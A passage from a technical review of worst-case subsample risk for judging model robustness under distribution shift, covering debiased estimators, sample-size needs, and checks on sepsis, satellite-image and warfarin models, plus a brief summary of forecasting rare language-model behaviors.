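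These rates describe what happens as n grows, so they cannot show whether a particular regression on 10,000 patients is accurate enough. An evaluator can compare regressions by their mean squared error on held-out data, but the condition concerns the largest error, and a regression with a low average error can still be badly wrong for a rare group. Subbaswamy and colleagues explain that if the regression never converges to μ, the estimate of R need not converge either. If the regression converges too slowly, the estimate may still converge to R while the interval is wrong.

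Kallus adds two refinements that also apply to the risk curve. The first is for an interval on the gap between R at alpha = 0.2 and the ordinary expected loss. It calculates each person's contribution to both estimates and uses the variance of the difference, which gives a narrower interval when the two levels are close together. The second is to sort separate estimates at many levels into the right order, because they may rise where the true curve falls. Sorting can only improve the estimated curve.

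### How many cases a severe test needs

The debiased estimate is essentially the average loss of αn selected patients, so its standard error is roughly σ/√(αn), where σ is the standard deviation of the loss within the worst subsample. With 10,000 patients and alpha = 0.05, the estimate is therefore about as precise as an average over 500 patients. The table applies this formula to the five kinds, with a 0-1 loss and 10,000 patients.

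| alpha | Patients in the subsample | R | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.15 | ± 0.007 |
| 0.5 | 5,000 | 0.24 | ± 0.012 |
| 0.2 | 2,000 | 0.40 | ± 0.021 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.50 | ± 0.031 |
| 0.05 | 500 | 0.60 | ± 0.043 |

The full variance formula gives slightly wider intervals, for instance ± 0.023 at alpha = 0.2, because the number of D and E patients in the sample also varies. The evaluator would need about 46,000 patients to estimate R at alpha = 0.05 to within 0.02, but only about 1,200 to estimate the average error rate with the same precision.

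Subbaswamy and colleagues point out that their variance estimate contains the factor 1/α². This factor overstates how fast the variance grows as α shrinks, because only a fraction α of the patients are in the subsample and the rest contribute little. If the spread of the losses within the subsample stays about the same, the variance grows like 1/α. It can grow faster with squared error, because the patients with the highest average loss often also have the most variable losses.

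### Bounds for a fixed sample size

Li and colleagues also prove bounds that hold for any given n, instead of only in the limit. For losses between 0 and B, each fold's estimate satisfies, with probability at least 1 − 3δ,

$$|\hat R - R_\alpha| \le \frac{CB}{\alpha}\left(\sqrt{r^*}+\sqrt{\frac{K\log(2/\delta)}{n}}\right)+\frac{2}{\alpha}\,\|\bar\mu-\mu\|.$$

Here r* measures how flexible the chosen family of regressions is, μ̄ is the best regression in that family, and C is an unspecified constant. A more flexible family approximates μ more closely but has a larger r*, so the evaluator has to balance the two.

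Every term on the right is divided by alpha, so halving alpha doubles the bound but multiplies the standard error by only about 1.4. The bound is more pessimistic because it covers the case where all of the regression's errors fall in the worst subsample. For example, an average error of 0.01 over all patients could be an error of 0.20 on the worst 5% and zero on the rest.

For deep networks, r* is so large that this bound is meaningless. Li and colleagues therefore give another bound, which replaces r* with the regression's squared error on held-out data, relative to the best regression in the family. With this bound, a large network can be used safely as long as it predicts new losses well. However, the bound includes a term that shrinks only like n^(−1/4), so halving that term takes 16 times as much data. Another result covers unbounded losses, provided that extreme losses are about as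 rare as under a normal distribution.

Because C is unknown, an evaluator cannot calculate a numerical guarantee for 10,000 patients from these theorems. The theorems are more useful for judging how much a smaller alpha weakens the guarantee.

### A simulation with a known answer

Li and colleagues tested convergence on artificial data for which they could calculate R almost exactly. Each case has five independent, normally distributed inputs, and a linear rule determines the label. The rule is reversed for the 5% of cases where the first input exceeds 1.645, so a typical model will do badly on them. They used the hinge loss, which is zero when a prediction is correct by a large enough margin and rises steadily as the prediction moves in the wrong direction.

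They selected the worst-case subsample using the first input alone, with alpha = 0.3. To find the true value of R, they drew 150,000 values of that input, averaged the loss over 100,000 draws of the other four inputs for each value, and took the mean of the worst 30% of these averages, which was 0.647. They then repeated the estimation 40 times at each of nine sample sizes, from 1,000 to 256,000 cases, using half of each sample to fit boosted decision trees and the other half to estimate R.

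The estimates approached 0.647 as the samples grew. This supports the basic two-stage idea, but the case is easy because there is only one selection variable and a decision tree can find the edge of the bad region. The simulation gives little evidence about the correction, because Li and colleagues label the results with the symbol for the plug-in estimator. It also gives little evidence about the confidence intervals, because the reported means and error bars do not show how often an interval contained the true value.

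### The dispute over debiasing

Subbaswamy and colleagues use nearly the same estimator. The only difference, when no variables are held fixed, is that they do not minimize over η on the fold set aside. They insert a cut-off η̂ from the other folds:

$$\hat\eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}(\hat\mu-\hat\eta)_+ + \frac{1}{\alpha}\mathbf{1}\{\hat\mu\ge\hat\eta\}(\ell-\hat\mu),$$

averaged over the patients in the fold. Li and colleagues object that η̂ is then a second fitted component besides μ̂. In their view, the estimator would need a correction for errors in both, and it "does not appear debiased". They also call the proof incorrect. One of their complaints is that it cites Danskin's theorem, a result about how the minimum of a function changes, although the formula no longer contains a minimum.

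We can check the central claim by calculating how the estimator responds to small errors when the sample is infinitely large. An estimator is debiased if its derivative with respect to each fitted component is zero at the true values. Averaging over P turns the formula above into

$$S(\hat\mu,\hat\eta) = \hat\eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_P\big[\mathbf{1}\{\hat\mu\ge\hat\eta\}\,(\mu-\hat\eta)\big].$$

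If μ̂ is exactly right, S is the dual form before minimization, so its derivative with respect to the cut-off is

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial \eta} = 1-\frac{P(\mu\ge\eta)}{\alpha}.$$

At the true quantile, P(μ ≥ η) equals alpha and the derivative of S with respect to the cut-off η is zero. If μ is uniform between 0 and 1 and alpha is 0.2, the true cut-off is 0.80 and R is 0.90. With a cut-off of 0.85, S is 0.85 + 5 × 0.15²/2 = 0.906. An error of 0.05 in the cut-off therefore changes S by about 0.006, and an error of 0.01 changes it by 0.00025.

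The derivative with respect to μ is also zero. To check this, we replace the true function μ with μ + rg, where g is any bounded error and r is small, and keep the cut-off at its true value. The term with (μ̂ − η̂)₊ changes at the rate E[hg]/α and the residual correction changes at the rate −E[hg]/α, so the two cancel. The error also moves some patients across the cut-off, but only those whose μ is within about r of it. If μ has a density there, their share of the data is also proportional to r, so the effect of these moves is of order r² and adds nothing to the derivative.

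In the same example, a regression that predicts 0.05 too much for everyone would raise the plug-in from 0.90 to 0.95. With the cut-off kept at 0.80, S falls to 0.894, an error of about 0.006. If both components are wrong at once, the total error can be written exactly as

$$S-R_\alpha = (\hat\eta-\eta)\left(1-\frac{P(\hat\mu\ge\hat\eta)}{\alpha}\right)+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_P\big[(\hat h-h)(\mu-\eta)\big],$$

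where η and h are the true cut-off and selection function and ĥ is the fitted selection. Each term is a product of two errors: the error in the cut-off times the error in the subsample's size, and the misplacement of patients times their distance from the cut-off.

A separate cut-off therefore leaves no first-order bias, at least when μ has a density at the cut-off. Kallus reaches the same conclusion. He treats the quantile as its own fitted component and shows that the estimate is insensitive to small errors in all the components at once. His formula becomes the one that Subbaswamy and colleagues use for a single cut-off if we remove the parts that deal with treatment and use the highest values instead of the lowest.

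The derivatives do not show whether the published proof is sound. Patients enter or leave the subsample abruptly as the fitted values change, so the formula for a single patient has jumps. The standard theorem on debiased estimators requires this formula to be twice differentiable. Subbaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that it is not, and they bound the remaining error by a separate argument. Their derivative calculation moves the selection function gradually from the true one to the fitted one, but the estimator does not behave that way. Li and colleagues may therefore be right about steps of the proof even though the estimator has the property they deny.

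Kallus's theorem fills this gap for a single cut-off, but not for one that varies with immutable variables such as age and disease status. In that case, the evaluator has to estimate a function accurately at every value of those variables, and the argument still depends on the conditions that Subbaswamy and colleagues state.

The choice between the two estimators hardly matters for an ordinary covariate shift. With the same folds, regression and outside cut-off, the fixed-cut-off version never gives a lower estimate than the other, because the other minimizes the same expression. The difference is second order in the cut-off error, like the 0.006 and 0.00025 above.

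### Discrete selection variables

The density condition fails when the selection variables take only a few values. In the smoothed example, the cut-off at alpha = 0.2 is the predicted loss of C, 0.175. Selecting everyone at or above the cut-off includes all of C instead of a third of it, and the debiased formula gives 0.4125 instead of 0.40. The formula's derivative with respect to the cut-off is 1 − 0.30/0.20 = −0.5, so the cut-off error of 0.025 has a first-order effect of 0.0125.

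Subbaswamy and colleagues solve this by adding a small random number between 0 and ε to each predicted loss before finding the cut-off. The predictions for C then spread between 0.175 and 0.175 + ε. The cut-off falls two thirds of the way up this range, so the procedure selects the required random third of C. The noise changes R by at most ε. In the sepsis experiment, they set ε to 0.00001.

Discrete data can also lack a unique cut-off, but Kallus notes that this happens only at finitely many levels. For the five kinds, these levels are 0.05, 0.15, 0.30 and 0.60, where the subsample consists of whole kinds. An evaluator can avoid them by using, for example, 0.16 instead of 0.15.

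### False alarms from sparse regions

With 500 patients, a test at alpha = 0.05 depends on about 25 of them. If the model errs on 15% of every kind of patient, there is a 7% chance that it errs on at least seven of those 25. The estimated error rate would then be 28% or more, although the true rate is 15% for every kind of patient. An evaluator who checks ten separate groups of 25 has about an even chance of finding at least one such result.

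The preprint *Locally Certified Worst-Group Reliability under Covariate Shift* (2026) examines this problem for evaluators who reweight their data to match a known target population. In experiments on synthetic and census data, standard worst-subgroup evaluations often raised false alarms because a subgroup contained too little data. The paper proposes a confidence certificate for each subgroup based on its effective sample size. If that size is too small, the evaluator reports insufficient evidence instead of a failure.

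The effective sample size is usually calculated as the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. If 10 patients have a weight of 10 and 90 have a weight of 1, the effective sample size is 190²/1,090, or about 33, rather than 100. In worst-case subsampling, the selected patients have a weight of 1/α and all others have a weight of 0, so the effective sample size is αn. Reporting αn next to each point of the risk curve would show readers where the curve depends on only a few patients.

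### Extrapolating to rare failures

Some failures are too rare to estimate directly from any sample of practical size. With 1,000 cases, a level of 0.0001 corresponds to a tenth of a case, so an estimate at that level requires an assumption about how the highest losses continue beyond the data. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) makes such estimates for language models, which may answer billions of queries after being tested on a few thousand.

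A query's elicitation probability is the chance that the model's output shows a certain behavior, such as giving instructions for making a dangerous chemical. If the loss is 1 when the behavior occurs and 0 otherwise, this probability is μ for the query. It is much easier to estimate than μ for a patient, because an evaluator can run the same query many times or calculate the probability of a specific output directly from the model.

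The forecast concerns p(n), the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. This is the cut-off η at alpha = 1/n, so R at that alpha is at least p(n). Jones and colleagues transform each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p). They then fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of the share of queries above each one, and extend the line. Extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in large samples, gives some reason to expect a straight line, but other shapes are possible.

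The line implies that −log p(n) shrinks by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose p(n) is 10⁻⁶ for one query in 100 and 10⁻⁴ for one in 1,000. The size of the exponent has then fallen from 6 to 4, which is two thirds of its earlier value. Applying the same factor again gives a forecast of 10^(−2.67), or about 0.002, for one query in 10,000, and 10^(−1.78), or about 0.017, for one in 100,000. A behavior that almost never appears in a small test could therefore become likely over a large deployment.

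To check such forecasts, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fits a log-normal distribution to all the queries was too low 72% of the time. Since each forecast depends on ten queries, a different evaluation set can change it considerably.

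These forecasts account for the scale of deployment but not for a shift, because they assume that the evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution. A limit on the density ratio can account for both. If no kind of query becomes more than three times as common, the share of queries above any given probability can at most triple. The forecast for one query in 300,000 under P is therefore an upper limit for one in 100,000 under Q, if the extrapolation is right. In the example, this raises the figure from 0.017 to 0.034.

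## Checks against another hospital and later years

A confidence interval around R indicates only how precisely an evaluator has estimated the loss on the worst subsample of the evaluation data. Whether R predicts performance at a new hospital also depends on the assumptions behind the bound, so an evaluator has to test this by computing R first and then comparing it with the loss on cases from another place or a later period. Subbaswamy and colleagues made this comparison with a second hospital, and Li and colleagues made it with satellite images taken several years later.

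### A sepsis model at a second hospital

Subbaswamy and colleagues used four years of emergency department records from Hospital A. Of the 278,947 encounters, 2.1% involved sepsis. The model was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. Its 17 features were the minimum, maximum and median of three vital signs and two lab tests, plus age and gender. It also received indicators of which lab tests the doctors had ordered. The researchers held out 10,000 patients for the evaluation.

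The evaluation let only test orders shift and held age, gender and sepsis status fixed. It used the 0-1 loss, so the worst-case accuracy is 1 − R.

Hospital B belongs to the same network and supplied 96,574 encounters. The age distributions at the two hospitals were very similar, and 39% of the patients at B were female, compared with 42% at A. About 72% of patients at each hospital had a white blood cell count. But doctors ordered a test for lactate, a blood marker that rises in severe sepsis, for 11% of patients at A and 23% at B.

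At alpha = 0.39, the worst subsample had the same testing rate as Hospital B, so the researchers forecast that accuracy at B would be no lower than the worst-case accuracy at that alpha. When they ran the model on B's patients, its accuracy was lower than at A and roughly equal to this bound, well inside the 95% confidence interval.

Tested patients make up 11% of the data, so even a subsample that includes all of them has a testing rate of at most 0.11/alpha. This rate can reach 23% only if alpha is at most 11/23 = 0.48. An evaluator who had chosen alpha = 0.6 without knowing about Hospital B would have allowed for a testing rate of at most 18%.

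At alpha = 0.39, tested patients could make up at most 28% of the subsample, but they made up only 23% of the worst one. That is 0.39 × 0.23 = 9% of the data, or about 900 of the 1,100 tested patients in the evaluation sample. The constraint on age, gender and sepsis status can explain why the rest were left out. If doctors test more than 39% of some group, such as older patients with sepsis, the subsample can't include all the tested patients in that group. In other groups, the model may do better on tested patients, in which case the worst subsample includes untested patients first.

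### How much the match shows

The forecast could have failed, since accuracy at B might have been far below the worst-case curve. It required only B's overall testing rate, which a hospital can report before it uses the model. Reweighting the evaluation data exactly would have required knowing how often B's doctors tested patients of each age and gender, with and without sepsis.

The check at hospital B set alpha from that hospital's own rate, so it was not a forecast for an unknown hospital. It was also a single comparison, which would succeed half the time even if such bounds failed at half of all hospitals. Hospital B was a favorable case too, because hospitals in one network may share record systems and treatment guidelines, which makes the distribution of outcomes given the inputs more likely to be the same.

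The close agreement is a little surprising because R is meant to be a worst case. Accuracy at B should equal the worst-case accuracy only if B's doctors order their extra tests in about the most harmful pattern that the limit allows, and there is no obvious reason why they would. Something else, such as the prevalence of sepsis, may have lowered the accuracy at B. Prevalence was 2.8% at B, a third higher than at A, while the worst subsample kept A's prevalence of 2.1%.

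Suppose the model misses half of the patients with sepsis and raises a false alarm for 0.5% of the others. Its accuracy is then 98.5% at A and 98.1% at B, even if testing has no effect on its errors. This drop matters because Subbaswamy and colleagues report that doubling the testing rate reduced accuracy only slightly. The agreement could therefore be partly a coincidence, since they held prevalence fixed when they estimated the effect of testing, and a difference in prevalence could lower accuracy by a similar amount.

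Accuracy is also a weak measure when so few patients have sepsis. A model that never predicts sepsis is 97.9% accurate at Hospital A and 97.2% accurate at B. If a real model began to miss 60% of sepsis patients instead of 50%, its accuracy at A would fall by only 0.2 percentage points. That change would matter a great deal to the patients, but the check could not have detected it. The worst subsample contains about 3,900 patients, so with an error rate near 2%, the 95% interval is at least ±0.4 points.

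Giving missed cases more weight in the loss would make the check more relevant to them but less precise. At alpha = 0.39, the worst subsample contains only about 82 patients with sepsis, so a miss rate near 50% would have an interval of roughly ± 11 points.

### Satellite images from later years

The satellite study has more models and a clearer shift. Its images come from the Functional Map of the World dataset, which covers 62 categories of land use. Li and colleagues computed the worst-case loss on 11,483 validation images taken up to 2013 and then tested the same models on 22,108 images from 2016 to 2018.

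Three of the four models learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, before training on satellite images. Two of these, DenseNet ERM and DPN-68, use different network designs but the same ordinary training, which minimizes the average loss. The third, DenseNet IRM, adds a penalty for relying on features whose relationship to the label differs between parts of the data. The fourth model, CLIP WiSE-FT, is based on CLIP.

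Li and colleagues report that CLIP recognized 19.3% of the validation images correctly without further training and 70.2% after training on satellite images. They averaged the parameters of the two versions, weighting the original 0.6 and the trained one 0.4. They chose these weights to make the mixture about as accurate as the other models.

The loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct category. A model that gives every category a probability of 1/62 has a loss of 4.13 on every image.

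| Model | Loss to 2013 | Loss 2016–2018 | Loss in Africa, 2016–2018 | Accuracy to 2013 | Accuracy 2016–2018 | Accuracy in Africa, 2016–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP WiSE-FT | 2.78 | 2.84 | 3.08 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| DenseNet ERM | 2.78 | 3.50 | 5.41 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| DenseNet IRM | 2.44 | 2.94 | 4.46 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| DPN-68 | 2.75 | 3.55 | 5.61 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.31 |

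The top three models cannot be distinguished by their accuracy on the validation images. DenseNet IRM has the lowest average loss of the three, but CLIP WiSE-FT has the lowest worst-case loss, by a margin that grows as alpha decreases. CLIP WiSE-FT also has the lowest worst-case loss when the subsample is selected by region, year and category instead of all the metadata, and when the selection uses a text encoding of the category.

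On the later images, CLIP WiSE-FT was the most accurate model and had the lowest loss. It led the next-best models by three percentage points of accuracy, more than the sampling error of about one point for this many images. Choosing DenseNet IRM instead, for its low average loss, would have lowered accuracy by five points overall and seven in Africa. DenseNet IRM's loss was slightly higher overall (2.94 against 2.84) but much higher in Africa (4.46 against 3.08).

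### Did the test rank the models correctly?

Li and colleagues compared two more pairs of models, each with a different CLIP mixture and an ImageNet network of about the same validation accuracy. The two mixtures gave the trained version weights of 0.24 and 0.27.

| Model | Accuracy to 2013 | Loss to 2013 | R at alpha = 0.10 | Accuracy 2016–2018 | Loss 2016–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, weight 0.24 | 0.47 | 2.84 | 3.47 | 0.45 | 2.85 |
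| ResNet-18 | 0.48 | 2.84 | 5.05 | 0.40 | 3.36 |
| CLIP, weight 0.27 | 0.51 | 3.07 | 3.54 | 0.48 | 3.08 |
| VGG-11 | 0.51 | 3.06 | 6.07 | 0.45 | 3.68 |

Ranking these four models by R gives the same order as ranking them by later loss. Average validation loss does not give this order, because it is the same for the first two models and slightly higher for the second CLIP mixture than for VGG-11. R predicts the order of later accuracy less well. ResNet-18 has a lower R than VGG-11 but was five points less accurate on the later images, and the CLIP mixture with the lowest R was only as accurate as VGG-11.

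This is good evidence that R can separate models that look equal on average, but most of it comes from a single contrast. In all three comparisons, a CLIP mixture beats ImageNet networks. Li and colleagues included CLIP because other researchers had already reported that it coped well with distribution shift and that mixtures of this kind did well on this dataset. Their test therefore recovered a known difference, and it remains uncertain how well R would rank models whose robustness is not yet known.

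They also adjusted CLIP, which affects the comparison. The mixture in the first table originally had an average validation loss of 1.6, far below the 2.44 to 2.78 of the other models, so an ordinary comparison of average losses would have selected it. They then changed its temperature so that CLIP's average loss matched that of the worst of the other models. Changing the temperature makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme without changing which category is most probable.

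The experiment removed CLIP's advantage in average loss to test whether the worst-case loss would still reveal its robustness. That is a reasonable way to test the method, but the ordinary comparison failed because the experiment's design made it uninformative. In practice, the evaluator could have chosen CLIP on its average loss.

The temperature change may also have helped CLIP in the worst case. A model's average loss can rise because the model becomes overconfident, so that its errors produce larger losses, or because it becomes too cautious, so that all its losses move toward 4.13. The figures for Africa suggest that CLIP had become too cautious. Its accuracy there was 0.38 instead of 0.61, but its loss was 3.08, only slightly above the validation average of 2.78. An overconfident model with that many errors would have had a much higher loss.

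Under cross-entropy, a more cautious model can have a lower R even if it makes just as many mistakes. A model that ignores the image and gives each category a probability of 1/62 has R = 4.13 at every alpha. At alpha = 0.10, that is lower than the R of both ResNet-18 and VGG-11, although random guessing would be right on fewer than 2% of images. DenseNet ERM and DPN-68 did worse than 4.13 in Africa, where they were right on about a third of the images, so they must have been very confident in many wrong answers. Li and colleagues also think overconfidence explains part of DenseNet ERM's poor worst-case loss.

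Temperature does not affect accuracy, so the later accuracies are the more convincing evidence for CLIP. An evaluator could compute R with the 0-1 loss to rank models by how often they will be wrong. Li and colleagues mention this option but leave thorough study to future work, because the discrete loss makes μ harder to estimate.

### Did it bound their later loss?

R can rank models correctly without being an upper bound. If R were two units too low for every model, the order would be the same, but a regulator who relied on the value of R would approve models that fail.

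In the second table, R at alpha = 0.10 is higher than the later loss for all four models. The margin ranges from 0.46, for the CLIP mixture with weight 0.27, to 2.39, for VGG-11. But nobody had shown that alpha = 0.10 was the right level for this shift. It allows any kind of image to become up to ten times as common, so the bound can easily hold. For VGG-11, R is 3.01 above the validation average, while the loss rose by 0.62. For the two CLIP mixtures, the loss rose by only 0.01, so their results hardly test the bound.

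Li and colleagues plot worst-case loss curves for the four main models but do not compare them with the later losses at a level chosen to match the shift. They claim that the method selects the model that does best in later years, and the results support that claim better than they support a numerical guarantee.

The theoretical guarantee does not cover the images from 2016 to 2018, because year is one of the selection variables and no validation image comes from those years. The density ratio for those years is therefore infinite, and no choice of alpha guarantees a bound. Leaving out the year would avoid this problem, but the evaluator would then have to assume that a model's expected loss on images with the same region, cloudiness and other metadata does not change over time.

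Other differences between the periods make that assumption doubtful. Li and colleagues found that the later African images included many houses and apartment buildings, which were much less prominent in the earlier African data. If the selection variables include region but not category, this change in building types can raise the expected loss within Africa. If the variables include both, the ratio for African residential images may be far above ten.

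Li and colleagues plotted the individual losses against the fitted values of μ and concluded that the regression may consistently understate the highest losses, which would make the estimate of R too low. The understatement was worse for DenseNet ERM than for CLIP, so correcting it would probably widen CLIP's lead. An understated R therefore doesn't change this ranking, but it can make the bound for either model too low.

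The same dataset allows a fairer test of the bound because it also contains 19,915 images from 2013 to 2016. An evaluator could use these to measure how quickly the mix of regions and categories changes, choose α for the next few years from that rate, and only then look at the losses from 2016 to 2018. If the later loss exceeded R, the evaluator could check whether a density ratio had gone above 1/α or whether the loss on the same kinds of image had changed.

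### What later studies add

Direct checks of this forecast seem to be rare. Subbaswamy and colleagues' 2024 test of the patient deterioration model used 60,998 encounters from five hospitals. To check the search method, they made artificial data that included a group the model served badly, and tested whether the method found it. This validates the search for weak groups, but not the bound for a new site. The data from the five hospitals could be used to test that bound, by leaving out each hospital in turn and forecasting its loss from the other four.

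A much larger study, *Beyond Reweighting* (Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler, 2024), tested the covariate shift assumption in social science experiments. It analyzed 680 studies of 25 hypotheses at 65 sites, where different laboratories had repeated the same experiments as closely as they could. For each pair of sites, it used the full data from one and only the participants' characteristics from the other to construct an interval for the second site's result, then counted how often the actual result fell inside.

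Intervals that adjusted for characteristics such as age, education and political ideology, and assumed that nothing else differed, missed the actual result too often. The study concerns the effects of experimental treatments, not the losses of prediction models, so its miss rate does not carry over to R. But it shows that the assumption can fail even when every site follows the same protocol, so one successful comparison between two hospitals is only limited evidence that the assumption holds.

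Jin and colleagues also tried intervals that allow for the worst change in outcomes given the characteristics, up to a set limit. When the researchers chose the limit from the data, which they call unrealistic, these intervals contained the results often enough but were too wide. On a standardized scale, the change in outcomes given the characteristics was usually smaller than the change in the characteristics themselves. A third set of intervals, which used the change in the characteristics as the limit, was reliable and much shorter.

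If the same pattern held for medical models, an evaluator with a sample of a new hospital's inputs could choose the margin to add to R based on the shift visible in that sample. Jin and colleagues limit their finding to sites that differ through many small, unplanned variations. They would not apply it to a comparison between university students and middle-aged participants, and a move from a general hospital to a cancer center seems closer to that case.

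The size of the drop can vary greatly between medical tasks. *Auto-MD-bench* (2026) evaluates AI agents that build medical prediction models, and compares the models' scores on the original population with their scores on another. Performance changed little on cancer registry data from a later period and on intensive-care patients from new hospitals. On sepsis at a new hospital, the models reached 41% to 63% of their original score. When the agents had access to 500 labeled cases from the new hospital, the range was 34% to 67%, so the extra data did not reliably solve the problem.

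According to the benchmark, performance under a population shift has to be evaluated and cannot be inferred from the main score. R is supposed to supply that information without data from the new site. One could test this by computing risk curves on each task's original data and checking whether they are steeper for the sepsis models than for the intensive-care models. If they are not, the sepsis models probably failed because of new kinds of patient or changed outcomes, which R cannot detect.

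Checks at a new hospital should also separate patients who resemble the evaluation data from those who do not. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) does this with a similarity score and finds markedly worse performance on the dissimilar patients in every case it examines. The usual overall figure is a weighted average of the two groups. Since the bound covers only the kinds of case found in the evaluation data, R should be compared with the loss on the similar patients, and the dissimilar ones need a separate allowance. Without this separation, many unfamiliar patients could make a correct bound look wrong, and very easy patients could hide a failed bound.

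Once outcomes from both sites are available, an evaluator can also check whether the test identified the right patients. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) presents a method for finding subgroups in which a model's performance falls unusually far when it moves to another site or stays in use for years. Comparing these subgroups with the worst subsample would be a stricter check than comparing two averages, because the averages can agree even if the model fails on entirely different patients from those in the subsample.

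## Comparing models and naming the conditions in which they fail

The model with the lower average loss can have the higher risk curve at small alpha. The model in the five-kind example has an average loss of 0.15, but its R rises above 0.18 when alpha is below 0.77. A competitor with a loss of 0.18 on every kind of case would have an R of 0.18 at every alpha. If a reviewer thinks some kind of case could become more than 1.3 times as common, the competitor has the better guarantee.

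A reviewer can use the risk curves to choose between models, and the worst subsample to describe the conditions in which the chosen model does badly.

### Models on their own worst subsamples

The best dose of warfarin can differ between patients by a factor of ten, and doctors usually find it by trial and error. Earlier research found that a linear model predicts the dose better on average than neural networks, boosting and several other methods. Li and colleagues asked whether the linear model also performs well on the patients for whom its predictions are worst. Using data on 4,788 patients, they compared linear regression with ridge regression (which penalizes large coefficients), random forests and XGBoost.

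The curve for linear regression closely matched the others down to alpha = 0.05. Li and colleagues conclude that the linear model can be chosen for its simplicity without losing robustness. However, all four models did much worse on small subsamples. At alpha = 0.05, the loss was as much as six times the average. The loss is a squared error, so the typical error was about 2.4 times as large.

It is unclear whether a better model could avoid this. With squared error, μ(x) is the variance of the best dose among patients with the same inputs plus the squared gap between the prediction and their average best dose. No model with the same inputs can reduce that variance. Since four models failed to a similar degree, the records may lack something that determines the best dose for these patients. If so, the developers would gain more from collecting that information than from trying a fifth model.

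The comparison could also have missed moderate differences, because the worst 5% of 4,788 patients is at most 240 people. The error bars show how much the results varied over 50 random runs, not the uncertainty from having so few patients.

Subbaswamy and colleagues compared two sepsis models on the records from Hospital A. The "classical" model is the random forest that they also ran at Hospital B. The "robust" model is a random forest trained on the same data with the surgery estimator, a method meant to keep predictions stable when doctors change how they order tests. The robust model's lead grew as alpha fell, but was statistically significant only at alpha = 0.1 or less.

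An alpha of 0.1 allows testing to become up to ten times as common in some group of patients. The change in testing between the two hospitals corresponded to alpha = 0.39, and at that level the difference between the models was not significant. This evidence therefore gives a hospital like B little reason to prefer the robust model. A confidence interval for the difference between the two curves might detect a smaller gap, because both models made predictions for the same 10,000 patients.

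Both studies score each model on its own worst subsample, so two models' values of R at the same alpha may come from different patients. Comparing these values is right for a reviewer who wants the model with the lowest upper bound, but it doesn't show which model would do better at a particular hospital.

### Comparison with an existing standard

Subbaswamy and colleagues used a different comparison for qSOFA, a simple score that hospitals commonly use to detect deteriorating patients. They found the subsamples on which the classical model performed worst and calculated the accuracy of qSOFA on those patients. The classical model was significantly more accurate at every alpha. They conclude that the model is safe relative to the standard of care under a variety of test ordering patterns.

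The comparison is demanding because it uses the patients on whom the classical model does worst, but it does not cover every permitted population. The table gives an invented example with four equal groups of patients.

| Group | Loss of the new model | Loss of the old score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 | −0.20 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.10 | +0.10 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.30 | −0.20 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.30 | −0.20 |

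The new model has a lower average loss than the old score on group 1, its worst quarter of patients (0.40 versus 0.60), on its worst half (0.30 versus 0.35), and on all patients (0.20 versus 0.325). Yet a clinic that mainly treats group 2 would do better to keep the old score.

A reviewer can find such clinics by using the difference in loss as the loss function. At alpha = 0.25, the highest average difference is 0.10, in group 2. At alpha = 0.5 it is −0.05, so the new model is better in every population where no group more than doubles its share. The highest average difference is zero at alpha = 0.375, which corresponds to a limit of 2.67 on the density ratio.

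The comparison also depends on the choice of loss. Subbaswamy and colleagues hold disease status fixed, so 2.1% of the patients in every subsample have sepsis. A model that never predicts sepsis would be 97.9% accurate at every alpha, and its risk curve would be flat. It would also beat any score that is wrong for more than 2.1% of patients, including one that detects most cases of sepsis but raises some false alarms. Before concluding from this comparison that a model is safe, a reviewer should repeat it with a loss that counts missed cases more heavily.

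### From the worst subsample to a condition of use

To turn a worst subsample into a warning, the reviewer has to find out how it differs from the full data. In the sepsis study, the testing rate rose as alpha fell, which suggests warning hospitals that order many tests. Subbaswamy and colleagues also found that having sepsis was less correlated with having a test ordered in smaller worst subsamples. They conclude that the model will do worse at hospitals that test patients widely instead of selectively.

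A likely explanation is that the model uses the test order itself as a sign of sepsis. Suppose 2.1% of a hospital's patients have sepsis, and the hospital tests 11% of all patients, including 80% of those with sepsis. About 15% of the tested patients then have sepsis, and the correlation between being tested and having sepsis is 0.32. If a second hospital has the same sepsis rate and also tests 80% of patients with sepsis, but tests 23% of patients overall, only about 7% of its tested patients have sepsis, and the correlation is 0.20. A model that learned the link between testing and sepsis at the first hospital would overestimate the risk for tested patients at the second.

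This gives a more useful condition than the testing rate alone. A hospital can calculate the correlation before buying the model, using only the diagnoses and test orders in its own past records. The reviewer can also judge how serious the problem is from the drop in accuracy. Accuracy fell only slightly when the testing rate doubled, so Subbaswamy and colleagues consider the model safe under a wide range of ordering patterns. They suggest that developers could still improve it for settings where the correlation is small or negative.

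They describe such findings as a possible basis for a "warning label." The label would be better supported if the reviewer also measured the model's loss directly among tested patients without sepsis, because a feature that is common in the worst subsample may only correlate with the real cause of the high loss, as testing did with old age in the earlier example.

### From the worst subsample to named subgroups

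A reviewer can describe the subsample by looking at one or two rates when there is a single mutable variable, but needs an algorithm when there are dozens. Subbaswamy and colleagues developed AFISP (Algorithmic Framework for Identifying Subgroups with Performance disparities) for their 2024 test of the patient deterioration model. It produces short descriptions such as "patients with sepsis and anemia."

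Deterioration here means death in the hospital, an unexpected transfer to intensive care, or a long stay there. The researchers built their own model, inspired by a system called the advanced alert monitor, so the results do not describe the original system. They trained the model at one of five Johns Hopkins hospitals and evaluated it on encounters from all five between 2016 and 2021.

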